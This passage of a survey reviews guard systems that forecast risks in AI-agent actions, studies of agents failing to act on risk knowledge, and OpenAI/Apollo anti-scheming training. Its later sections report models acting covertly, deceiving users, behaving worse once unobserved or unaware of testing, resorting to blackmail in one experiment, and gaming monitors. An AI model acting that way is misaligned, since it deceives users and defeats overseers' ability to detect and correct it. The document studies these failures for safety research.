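The next table compares DreamGuard with other guards on recorded SafetyDrift runs and in a live test, where each guard checked the actions of a working GPT-5.1 agent. The live test had 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones, all with simulated tools.

| Guard | SafetyDrift: unsafe runs caught | SafetyDrift: safe runs interrupted | Live test: safety | Live test: harmless tasks finished |
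|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18.75% | 94.23% |
| PolicyGuard | 22.2% | 66.7% | 50.00% | 80.77% |
| GuardAgent | 88.9% | 66.7% | 50.00% | 76.92% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 31.25% | 90.38% |
| TS-Guard | – | – | 66.67% | 90.38% |
| SafePred | 37.0% | 44.4% | 41.67% | 67.31% |
| TRACES | 96.3% | 33.3% | 56.25% | 90.38% |
| DreamGuard | 96.3% | 3.7% | 72.92% | 90.38% |

SafePred, TRACES and DreamGuard forecast consequences or track how risk develops, while the other guards are mainly reactive. DreamGuard's clearest advantage is its low rate of false alarms on SafetyDrift. In the live test, it caught 35 unsafe cases and the reactive TS-Guard caught 32. With either guard, the agent finished 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, two fewer than without a guard. Lin and colleagues had set $\alpha$ to 0.6 for this test, which would tolerate false alarms in 60% of safe runs, so the target was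 a poor guide to how much the guard would interfere.

DreamGuard also intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs, which is consistent with 26 of 27 runs. The best of the other guards did so in 87.1%, but most of the other guards' percentages are consistent with a total of 31 runs, so DreamGuard may have been scored on a different set. On average, DreamGuard intervened 3.63 steps before the hazardous action. In training, the target for the prefix-risk score was 0 at any point more than three steps before a hazard, so in at least some runs the guard intervened at a point that would have been labelled harmless in training. It may have learned to recognise the kind of task that ends badly in SafetyDrift, as well as signs that a particular hazard is near.

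DreamGuard did less well in one of the paper's own examples, where it gave no warning before the step labelled hazardous. An agent was updating a software library, and the guard let seven actions pass with scores that peaked at 0.34 and then fell almost to zero. It held the eighth, a request to Python's public package index and the step labelled hazardous, with a score of 0.92. The label is debatable, because the command that passed one step earlier normally queries the same index.

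Better evidence that the forecast is useful comes from ASSE-Security, a benchmark of security problems. When Lin and colleagues had the guard score the present latent state instead of the predicted one, its false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, and it caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

### ProbGuard: a forecast as a probability

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, uses a world model small enough to draw on a sheet of paper. It describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts and learns from recorded runs how often one combination of these facts follows another. The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Unlike the Markov decision process in ACAS X, the chain has no separate actions to choose from, because its probabilities already include the agent's usual behaviour.

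In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The model has four states. In their data, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps, or about 17%. The other probabilities here are invented.

| Present state | Next: stove off | Next: on, in kitchen | Next: on, away | Next: away too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
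| Stove off, in kitchen | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Stove on, in kitchen | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stove on, away | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Away too long (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely such a model is to satisfy a rule, in this case never reaching the unsafe state. The calculation works backwards, as in ACAS X. With one step to go, an agent that is away stays safe with probability 0.8, and an agent in the kitchen is certain to. With two steps to go, the figures are 0.76 for an agent that is away and 0.96 for one in the kitchen with the stove on. With three steps to go, the chance for the agent that is away is

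$$0.6 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 0.76 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.728$$

Repeating this for every state gives:

| Present state | Safe for 1 step | Safe for 3 steps | Safe for 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off, in kitchen | 1 | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| Stove on, in kitchen | 1 | 0.932 | 0.891 |
| Stove on, away | 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.687 |

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes once the agent has left the kitchen if it predicts three steps ahead, but as soon as the stove is on if it predicts five. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability of staying safe is zero from every state, because an agent that cooks forever will eventually stay away too long. A model for unlimited prediction therefore needs a safe way to finish, such as completing the task.

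A Markov model predicts the next state from the current state alone. In the example, the third state doesn't record how long the agent has been away, so the model gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. Engineers could add a state for each minute, but they would need more recorded runs to estimate the extra probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out relevant history can bias the estimates.

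Some possible events may also be missing from the recordings. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that its designers consider possible, much like the correction in ReSonAte. If the agent was in a state 30 times and that state has three possible next states, a next state that the agent never reached gets a probability of 1 in 33. The guard can calculate its prediction for each state in advance and look it up while the agent runs, which takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

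### How ProbGuard performed

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The guard could stop the agent, or add a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider. A higher threshold makes the guard stricter.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
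| Stop, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm because it stopped the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent was safer than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5 and let it complete more work, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that led to collisions or traffic violations. It gave a warning before every one. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01, which is too short to be useful. At 0.7 the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but every safe drive also set off an alarm, so ProbGuard was no better at telling safe drives from unsafe ones than a guard that always raises the alarm.

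ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the probability it estimates is very likely to be close to the true one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. They used 30 for each, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested. They say they wanted to test whether the guard was useful with little data. Even with enough runs, an estimated 90% chance of staying safe could really be 80%, which would double the risk from 10% to 20%.

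### What people can inspect in each design

| | SafePred | DreamGuard | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A language model's general knowledge | A recurrent network trained on agent runs | A Markov chain with a few dozen states at most |
| Rules | Written prohibitions | Learned from labelled hazardous actions | A list of unsafe states |
| Risk estimate | A score for broken rules | Two scores and a combined one | A probability of staying safe |
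| Open to inspection | The rules, the forecast and the stated reasons | The scores and thresholds | Every state and probability |
| Guarantee | None | A limit on false alarms, if new safe runs resemble the old ones | A limit on estimation error, with enough runs and states that capture the relevant history |

SafePred's forecasts are the easiest to read, so a reviewer can notice, for instance, that one leaves out the package manager. But the text may not show what determined the verdict, a problem it shares with driving models that produce explanations in words. Nobody can read a forecast in DreamGuard's latent state, so people have to judge that guard by its results. An engineer can go through ProbGuard's whole model and find the faulty probability, provided somebody chose the right facts to include.

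Unlike the other two, ProbGuard estimates the risk of the present state, given what the agent usually does there, and can't compare two actions the agent might take next. If a company replaced the language model inside the agent, its probabilities might no longer apply. Each of the three designs relies on a single world model, whereas the Bayesian guard in the previous section checks an action against every plausible theory.

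### What the developers' own tests leave out

SafePred did much worse in Lin and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own, catching 37% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and interrupting 44% of the safe ones. Lin and colleagues had an interest in their own guard doing better, and SafePred's results depend on the rules and the language model it is given. But no competitor has tested DreamGuard or ProbGuard in a comparable way, so their published results may be just as favourable as those from SafePred's developers.

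The tests are also small. DreamGuard missed one of 27 unsafe SafetyDrift runs, a result compatible with missing about 16% of future unsafe runs, even if they came from the same source.

Language models supplied many of the labels. One judged whether agents had followed the rules in SafePred's tests, and GPT-5.5 labelled all the training data for JANUS. For three of DreamGuard's four benchmarks, GPT-5.1 suggested labels for hazardous actions where reliable ones were missing, and two people reviewed its suggestions. Before resolving their disagreements, the reviewers chose the same first hazardous step in 80% to 88% of runs. Human review helps, but where a model's judgment is final, the guard and the judge can make the same mistake. For example, if both wrongly label a change to the system's Python version as harmless, the test records a success.

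Unfamiliar tools are another gap. JANUS learned from simulated tools whose responses a language model made up. ProbGuard needs new code and new recordings for each kind of task. SafePred can attempt a forecast for any tool, but the forecast depends on what information its language model has about the tool. For example, a company might have an internal command called "refresh" that deletes a database and rebuilds it from last night's backup. A language model with no information about the command would probably forecast a harmless update. If the guard then allowed the command, the company would lose the orders recorded since the backup.

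## Whether language-model agents act on their risk predictions

Tests of predictive guards usually count how often an agent acts unsafely, which doesn't show whether the forecasts were right or whether the agent used them. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Weixiang Zhao and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested the predictions and the decisions separately.

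One recorded run shows how a correct forecast can fail to prevent harm. A simulated household agent has to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocks the first attempt and advises the agent to switch the strip off. The agent tries, but the simulator doesn't allow it, so the agent proposes pouring again. The strip is still live, but this time the guard's language model puts the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because the task requires pouring. The guard lets the agent pour, and the run fails its safety check.

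### Forecasts as advice and forecasts that can block

The study used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, in which the agent may use only certain tools and records and has to keep some information private. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Zhao and colleagues ran four language models on both, and in the main tests each model made its own forecasts as well as choosing the actions. They compared three conditions:

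- no prediction, where the agent relies on its own reasoning
- optional prediction, where the agent can ask for a forecast of a proposed action and then do as it likes
- prediction with power to block, where a guard checks proposed actions much as SafePred does, sends the risky ones back to the agent, and checks each revision

On digital workflows, the safety score is 100 if the agent stays within its limits on tools, records and information, and falls with each breach. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work.

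| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: can block | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional | Completion: can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

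A guard that could block actions raised the safety scores of all four models tested, although GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra finished noticeably less work with it. Optional forecasts lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

Some of these differences are probably chance. In further tests, Qwen chose the actions while another model made the forecasts, and each test had its own baseline without forecasts. Qwen's safety score in the three baselines was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a difference of about two points, such as GLM's drop of 1.9, could easily be noise. But optional forecasts lowered Qwen's score all three times, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, which makes that effect fairly convincing.

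Blocking helped less consistently in the household tasks. Without forecasts, the agents finished between 78% and 99% of the tasks, but only 20% to 28% of their runs were both successful and confirmed safe. The guard raised that share from 20% to 33% for Gemini, lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM, and hardly changed it for the other two.

The guard also made runs more expensive. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens largely determines what a run costs. A digital workflow took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with optional forecasts and 850,000 with a guard that could block actions, which is 6.3 times the first figure. Each check sends the rules and the run's history to the world model again, and each blocked action makes the agent replan. In household tasks, the guard roughly tripled the number of tokens.

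### Agents seldom ask for a forecast

When forecasts were optional, the agents requested at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows. In household tasks, Gemini requested forecasts in 16% of runs, Qwen in 7%, GLM in less than 1%, and GPT-5.6-Terra in none.

Agents usually changed their next action after a risk forecast, but the change seldom made the action safer. Of the forecasts that Zhao and colleagues could link to a next action in digital workflows, 88% to 95% were followed by a changed action. The recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was at most 20%, and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra. That model's safety score still rose by 2.6 points with optional forecasts, but this may be because it finished less work.

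Some agents treated a favorable forecast as sufficient reason to act. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked the world model for a forecast before filing the report, because filing would be irreversible. The world model found no violations and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent was right to ask for a forecast, but the forecast was wrong and the agent checked nothing else.

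Agents make poor use of even perfect forecasts, so bad forecasts aren't the whole explanation. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their surroundings in four game and robot tasks. In FrozenLake, for example, an agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The agent could try a step in the copy first and learn exactly what would happen. The next table shows results for six of the nine models they tested, averaged over the four tasks.

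| Model | Runs in which it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Of the nine models, six did worse with the copy available, one did the same and two did slightly better. When Qian and colleagues required every agent to simulate before acting, average success fell further. Many agents got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning. They also tended to use the copy to confirm a single idea instead of comparing several. Runs with more simulations failed more often, although hard tasks could cause both the extra simulations and the failures.

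Access to the simulation tool could help, as when GPT-5's success in FrozenLake rose from 77% to 89%. These tests measured task success, not safety, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But because the tool's predictions were exact, the tests isolate the step from prediction to action. A language-model agent has to decide whether to simulate, what to simulate and when to stop. Winfield's robots avoided these decisions because they automatically simulated every candidate action and compared the results using a fixed formula.

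### An accurate predictor can miss most risks

Zhao and colleagues also scored forecasts against recorded runs, so the forecasts could not influence an agent. They gave a predictor the run up to some point and the next proposed action, and it had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule.

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right. *Recall* is the share of risky actions that the predictor catches. They can differ greatly when risky actions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, or 5%:

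| Predictor | Risky actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Rarely warns | 10 | 5 | 95.5% | 20% |
| Often warns | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 80% |

The predictor that rarely warns has the highest accuracy but misses 40 of the 50 risky actions. The one that often warns has the lowest accuracy, but a guard that used it would stop four times as many risky actions, with 95 unnecessary interruptions. Similarly, among the seven models Zhao and colleagues tested as predictors, some had fairly high accuracy and low recall, while others with lower accuracy caught more of the risks.

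A guard should also identify the risk correctly. If the predictor that rarely warns identifies the correct rule for eight of the ten risks it catches, it has identified the problem in only 8 of the 55 cases where there was a risk or an alarm. Zhao and colleagues also measured this share, and it was often low when accuracy was high.

Recall generally fell when the models had to predict beyond the proposed action. They predicted up to five actions further ahead on digital workflows and up to two in household tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B on digital workflows, recall was lower at every later step than for the proposed action, whichever rules and prediction method the researchers used. In some models, recall rose again at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the surroundings of software agents, kept its recall comparatively stable when it judged the later step directly. Predicting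 the intermediate steps first did not consistently prevent the decline.

The scoring probably makes long forecasts look worse than they are. If an agent publishes private data at the third step and the predictor predicted this for the fourth, that counts as a missed risk at the third step and a false alarm at the fourth, even though the warning would have been useful. Long forecasts also require predicting what the agent will do next, which is a different problem from predicting the effects of a given action. SafePred's forecasts cover the rest of the task as a whole, and this test didn't score that kind of warning.

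### Replacing the forecasts with nonsense

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a forecast matters by altering what the blocking guard received or passed on to the agent in digital workflows. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a note that the workspace contains several folders. Compared with real forecasts, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.46 points to 88.6, and its completion score fell by 10.49 points to 71.9.

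Even when irrelevant text replaced the forecasts, the guard still had the world model's real verdict on whether each action was risky. It kept blocking the actions that the model flagged, but the agent no longer learned why. The explanations therefore seem to have added little to Qwen's safety, though they helped it finish its work. The experiment did not test whether the verdicts were useful, which could have been done by blocking the same number of actions at random. The gain from irrelevant text is also not much larger than the variation between Qwen's baselines, and Gemini had lower safety and completion with irrelevant text than with real forecasts.

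In a second version, the guard blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. In a third, the guard tried each action in a separate copy of the workflow and reported what happened.

| Feedback | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
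| Real forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100 | 4.7 |
| Trial runs | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

With reversed forecasts, all three models had their highest safety scores in this table and did almost no work, probably because most proposed actions are harmless. If a world model flags 5 actions in 100, a guard that reverses its forecasts blocks the other 95. An agent that hardly acts breaks few rules, and one that did nothing would score 100 for safety. Readers therefore need the completion score as well as the safety score to tell a good guard from one that stops the agent from working. ProbGuard's strictest setting had the same weakness.

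The trial runs are the closest the study came to perfect forecasts. Qwen and GLM were no safer with trial runs than with ordinary forecasts, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct information about single actions doesn't make a whole run safe. Gemini's safety score, however, rose by ten points and it finished slightly more work, so poor forecasts were probably its main problem.

The study used two simulated benchmarks but tested altered forecasts on only one. Two of its four agents are "Flash" models, built for speed, and a third has 27 billion parameters, so larger models might use forecasts better. The guard was a general language model following instructions. JANUS and DreamGuard were trained to predict risk and might have higher recall, as their developers' own tests suggest, but nobody has tested them with the same alterations.

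### Recognising a risk and acting on it

An agent can also ignore risks that the same language model recognises when somebody asks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 simulated situations. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the risky action is to delete files without checking whether they matter. The researchers tested each model in three ways:

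- When they described the situation in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, the models were right more than 98% of the time.
- When they showed the models the detailed record of a run containing the action, the models recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases.
- When they put the models in the agent's place just before the action, the models continued safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

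The design exaggerates the gap. Tang and colleagues took all 328 situations from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so they selected situations that agents handle badly. Every action they asked about was also risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on both sets of questions.

Because a model can recognise risks that it doesn't act on, a second copy of the same model can make an agent safer by checking its actions. Tang and colleagues used such a copy as a guard that criticised each proposed action, after rewriting the situation in general terms. With the guard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued safely in 79.6% of cases, compared with 18.3% on its own and 55.2% when instructed to be careful. GPT-4o's rate rose from 9.1% to 72.3%.

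Newer models do better, and their most common failure looks different. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded runs at a critical moment and asked 20 models for their next thought and action. It also changed one feature of a situation at a time. For example, a user asks the agent to schedule the shutdown of a computer that is running a video editor, and in the altered version the computer is running an intensive-care monitor.

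The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27% to 40% when there wasn't. Models acted more safely when their written reasoning identified the risk, but a small Llama model still acted unsafely about half the time after describing the harm that would follow. In the most common kind of unsafe case, the model's reasoning never mentioned the risk and the model did what the user had asked. For these models, failing to recognise a risk seems to be a bigger problem than recognising it and going ahead. Language models judged the results, and in a check they agreed with people 79% of the time about whether an action was safe.

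Once nobody could review an action before it took effect, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases in which they had previously acted safely. In one of these cases, models that had withheld customers' personal data released it when the user had authorised this in advance and was no longer available. The models should have become more careful, because the data were just as sensitive and nobody was left to catch a mistake.

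Agents also differ in whether they look for risks at all. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that, among four leading models, those that checked for danger most often weren't always the ones that stopped most often after finding it. Whether a model checked depended more on how severe the harm would be and how burdensome the check was than on how likely the harm was. The models therefore gave too little weight to probability, even though risk depends on both probability and severity.

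### Training a model to reason over written rules

Developers can also train the actor itself to apply the rules. In *deliberative alignment*, they teach a model to read a set of written rules and reason about them before it acts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this method on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to try to reduce *scheming*. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

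OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes rules that forbid covert actions and strategic deception and require the model to report any violations. If the model can't follow the rules, it must refuse to act and tell a person. If it is unsure whether something breaks the rules, it must assume that it does. This threshold is very cautious, much like that of the Bayesian guard, which relies on the worst plausible theory.

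The researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers built the evaluations and the training environments, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating what it had practised. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also quoted the rules in their reasoning and applied them to new tasks.

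The training reduced deception less in ordinary conversations. On a separate set of exchanges representative of real use, deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two results aren't directly comparable because the measurement methods differ, and admits that it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

### How much awareness of being tested explains

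Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Such remarks became more common after the anti-scheming training and after ordinary training to make models more capable. The researchers edited the models' reasoning to see whether the remarks affected behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed the remarks and decreased when they added some. Part of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

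Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 30% of the evaluations as tests, its measured rate is

$$0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 1\% = 14.3\%$$

If training only raises the share of tests the model recognises to 90%, the measured rate of covert action falls to 2.9%. In real use, where the model might suspect a test 10% of the time, the rate would still be 18.1%. With these numbers, awareness could explain a fivefold reduction but not a rate of 0.4%, because the model would act covertly 1% of the time even if it recognised every test. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much of the actual reduction came from awareness.

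As of November 2026, nobody outside the two organisations seems to have repeated the training. Other groups have studied the effect of awareness, with mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The edits had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

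Telling a model that it is being tested has a clearer effect. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying so at the start of each prompt greatly reduced bias in almost all the models that received it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), a similar cue made all 20 models less willing to start a war. Such a note may work partly as an instruction to behave well, so these experiments probably overstate the effect of a model's own suspicion that it is being tested.

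A model's written output may also be a poor measure of whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activations of six open-weight models. In every model, at least one layer separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. If recognition can influence a model without appearing in its reasoning, editing the reasoning would miss part of the effect, which might explain the small effects in Knecht's experiment. However, the internal signal may mostly reflect how test questions are worded.

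Researchers have tried suppressing the internal signal instead. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises an experiment in which a model stated that it was in a test in 71% of runs before suppression and 3% after. The model also used blackmail in 13 of 180 runs after suppression, having never done so before. This supports OpenAI's finding with a different method, although changing a model's activations can also affect unrelated behaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes could make a model give empty answers.

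Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research continued the work in Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to cover more than recognising tests. For example, the term includes a model following its user's instructions because a monitor might catch it disobeying, whether or not it is in a test. Such a model predicts consequences and acts on the prediction, but the consequence it avoids is getting caught. Apollo Research argues that if a model only pretends to be honest during training, rewarding its honest-looking answers teaches it to game its overseers, and that more capable models will be better at this.

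## What can be verified before deployment

Before releasing a system that reasons about its own risks, developers have to show that the reasoning will work in situations nobody has tried. The table shows how far researchers checked this in the earlier cases.

| Case | World model | Rules | What they checked | Method | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Model of flight and pilot response, turned into a table | Penalties for collisions and advisories | Safety of advisories under stated assumptions; collision risk | Theorem proving, simulation, flight tests | Whether pilots and traffic behave as modelled |
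| Consequence engine | Simulator in which people walk in straight lines | Human outcomes come before robot outcomes | Whether choices follow the rules, given the predictions | Model checking | Whether the predictions are right |
| RSS | Measured speeds and distances, assumed braking limits | Minimum distances | No collision with the car ahead while the assumptions hold | Theorem proving | The measurements and the braking limits |
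| ReSonAte | Diagram of threats and barriers | A limit on the collision rate | Estimated against observed collision rates | 608 simulated runs | Real roads and rare accidents |
| Bengio's guard | Weighted list of theories | Harm, as each theory predicts it | A limit on the probability of harm | Mathematical proof, slot-machine game | Whether the true theory is on the list |
| SafePred | A language model's general knowledge | Written prohibitions | Rule-breaking and finished tasks | Two benchmarks, 184 tasks | Delayed harm |
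| Guard tested by Zhao and colleagues | A language model's general knowledge | Limits on tools, records and information | Whether forecasts were right and agents used them | Recorded runs, altered forecasts | Larger models and guards trained to predict risk |
| OpenAI's o3 after anti-scheming training | The model's own knowledge | Written rules against covert actions | Rate of covert actions | 26 evaluations | Behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test |

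The proofs for ACAS X, the consequence engine and RSS hold only if the system's picture of its surroundings is right. The proof for Bengio's guard holds only if the right picture is among those the guard considers. The evidence for SafePred and o3 comes entirely from tests.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

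$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, developers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. To claim less than one failure in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. If a system passed 100 tasks, the number in SafePred's larger test, its failure rate could still be 3%.

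Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car with a safety target of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Showing by testing alone that the car meets this target would take three million hours of driving without an accident. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would need about a year, and they would share the road with people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

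Aviation's target is a thousand times stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby put the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at about one per billion flight hours. Testing a single system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once, without a break, would still take more than a century.

Any change to the system weakens the evidence from earlier testing. If a developer retrains the network that predicts where pedestrians will walk, the earlier test hours count towards the new version only if the developer can show that both versions behave alike in situations that matter for safety, which is hard to do for a neural network. Sifakis and Harel point out in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022) that over-the-air updates can now change a car's critical software, contrary to standard engineering practice.

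The trials also have to represent the conditions of real use, including situations that nobody has listed. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman that shows how much these can matter. Two systems each fail about once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to work:

- One system has 100 faults, and each causes a failure once in 100 million demands.
- The other has 100,000 faults, and each causes a failure once in 100 billion demands.

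Suppose two systems each fail once per million demands, one because of 100 equally likely faults and the other because of 100,000. After a billion demands, testers will almost certainly have seen every fault in the first system, about ten times each, but only about 1% of the faults in the second. If engineers repair every fault they have seen, the first system becomes nearly perfect, while the second still fails 0.99 times per million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby think the hard cases in driving are spread out like the second system's faults.

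Sifakis and Harel nevertheless conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. Engineers test ordinary software against a definite coverage standard, such as running every branch of the program. There is no agreed equivalent for a city street, and Sifakis and Harel say researchers still have to work out what would count as success.

### The argument for guarding learned parts

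Aircraft makers study the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. Testing then provides much stronger evidence, so they don't need a billion hours of tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, $n$ hours of testing without a failure make another $10n$ failure-free hours likely. Without that confidence, the chance of even another $n$ failure-free hours is about a half.

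An aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year would then need about 10,000 hours of testing. A clean first year would justify a larger fleet in the second. Koopman has criticised this kind of step-by-step release but accepts it when engineers have independent reasons for confidence at the start.

A neural network gives them no such reasons. Its developers train its millions or billions of weights on examples, and they can't explain why it should be right about an example it wasn't trained on. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to trust learned parts as little as possible and to guard them with simpler parts that engineers understand. They revised their report in 2025 to cover newer language models, which they said did not change their assessment.

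This works well when the guard can perceive its surroundings by conventional means, as a geofence does. A guard that has to recognise pedestrians usually needs machine learning. Engineers can then prove that the guard decides correctly about every pedestrian in its local model, but not that the model contains every pedestrian in the road.

Automatic emergency braking can avoid this difficulty because it doesn't need to know what an obstacle is, but it protects against fewer hazards. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. Emergency braking can also be too abrupt. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main software identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes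 hard.

They recommend adding a middle layer, another learned system with a different design that handles only safety. It would treat the box as an unknown obstruction and change lanes early, so the emergency system would rarely have to act. Nuclear power stations are arranged similarly: one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system needs very strong assurance. On-board risk reasoning would fit well in the middle layer, with a conventional last layer beneath it, as in the Fraunhofer design.

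### When two systems fail together

Two different systems are generally more reliable than one, but it is hard to show by how much. Suppose a main system and its guard each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the rate at which both fail is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or one in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby give this calculation and call it simplistic, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

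Suppose that one demand in 100,000 defeats both systems, perhaps because a person lands in front of the car from the next lane. Each system still fails once in 10,000 demands overall, so its other failures occur 9 times in 100,000. The rate at which both fail is now

$$10^{-5} + (9 \times 10^{-5})^2 \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-5}$$

The shared cases account for almost all of the pair's failures. The pair fails 1,000 times as often as it would if the two systems failed independently, and its failure rate is only ten times lower than that of either system alone.

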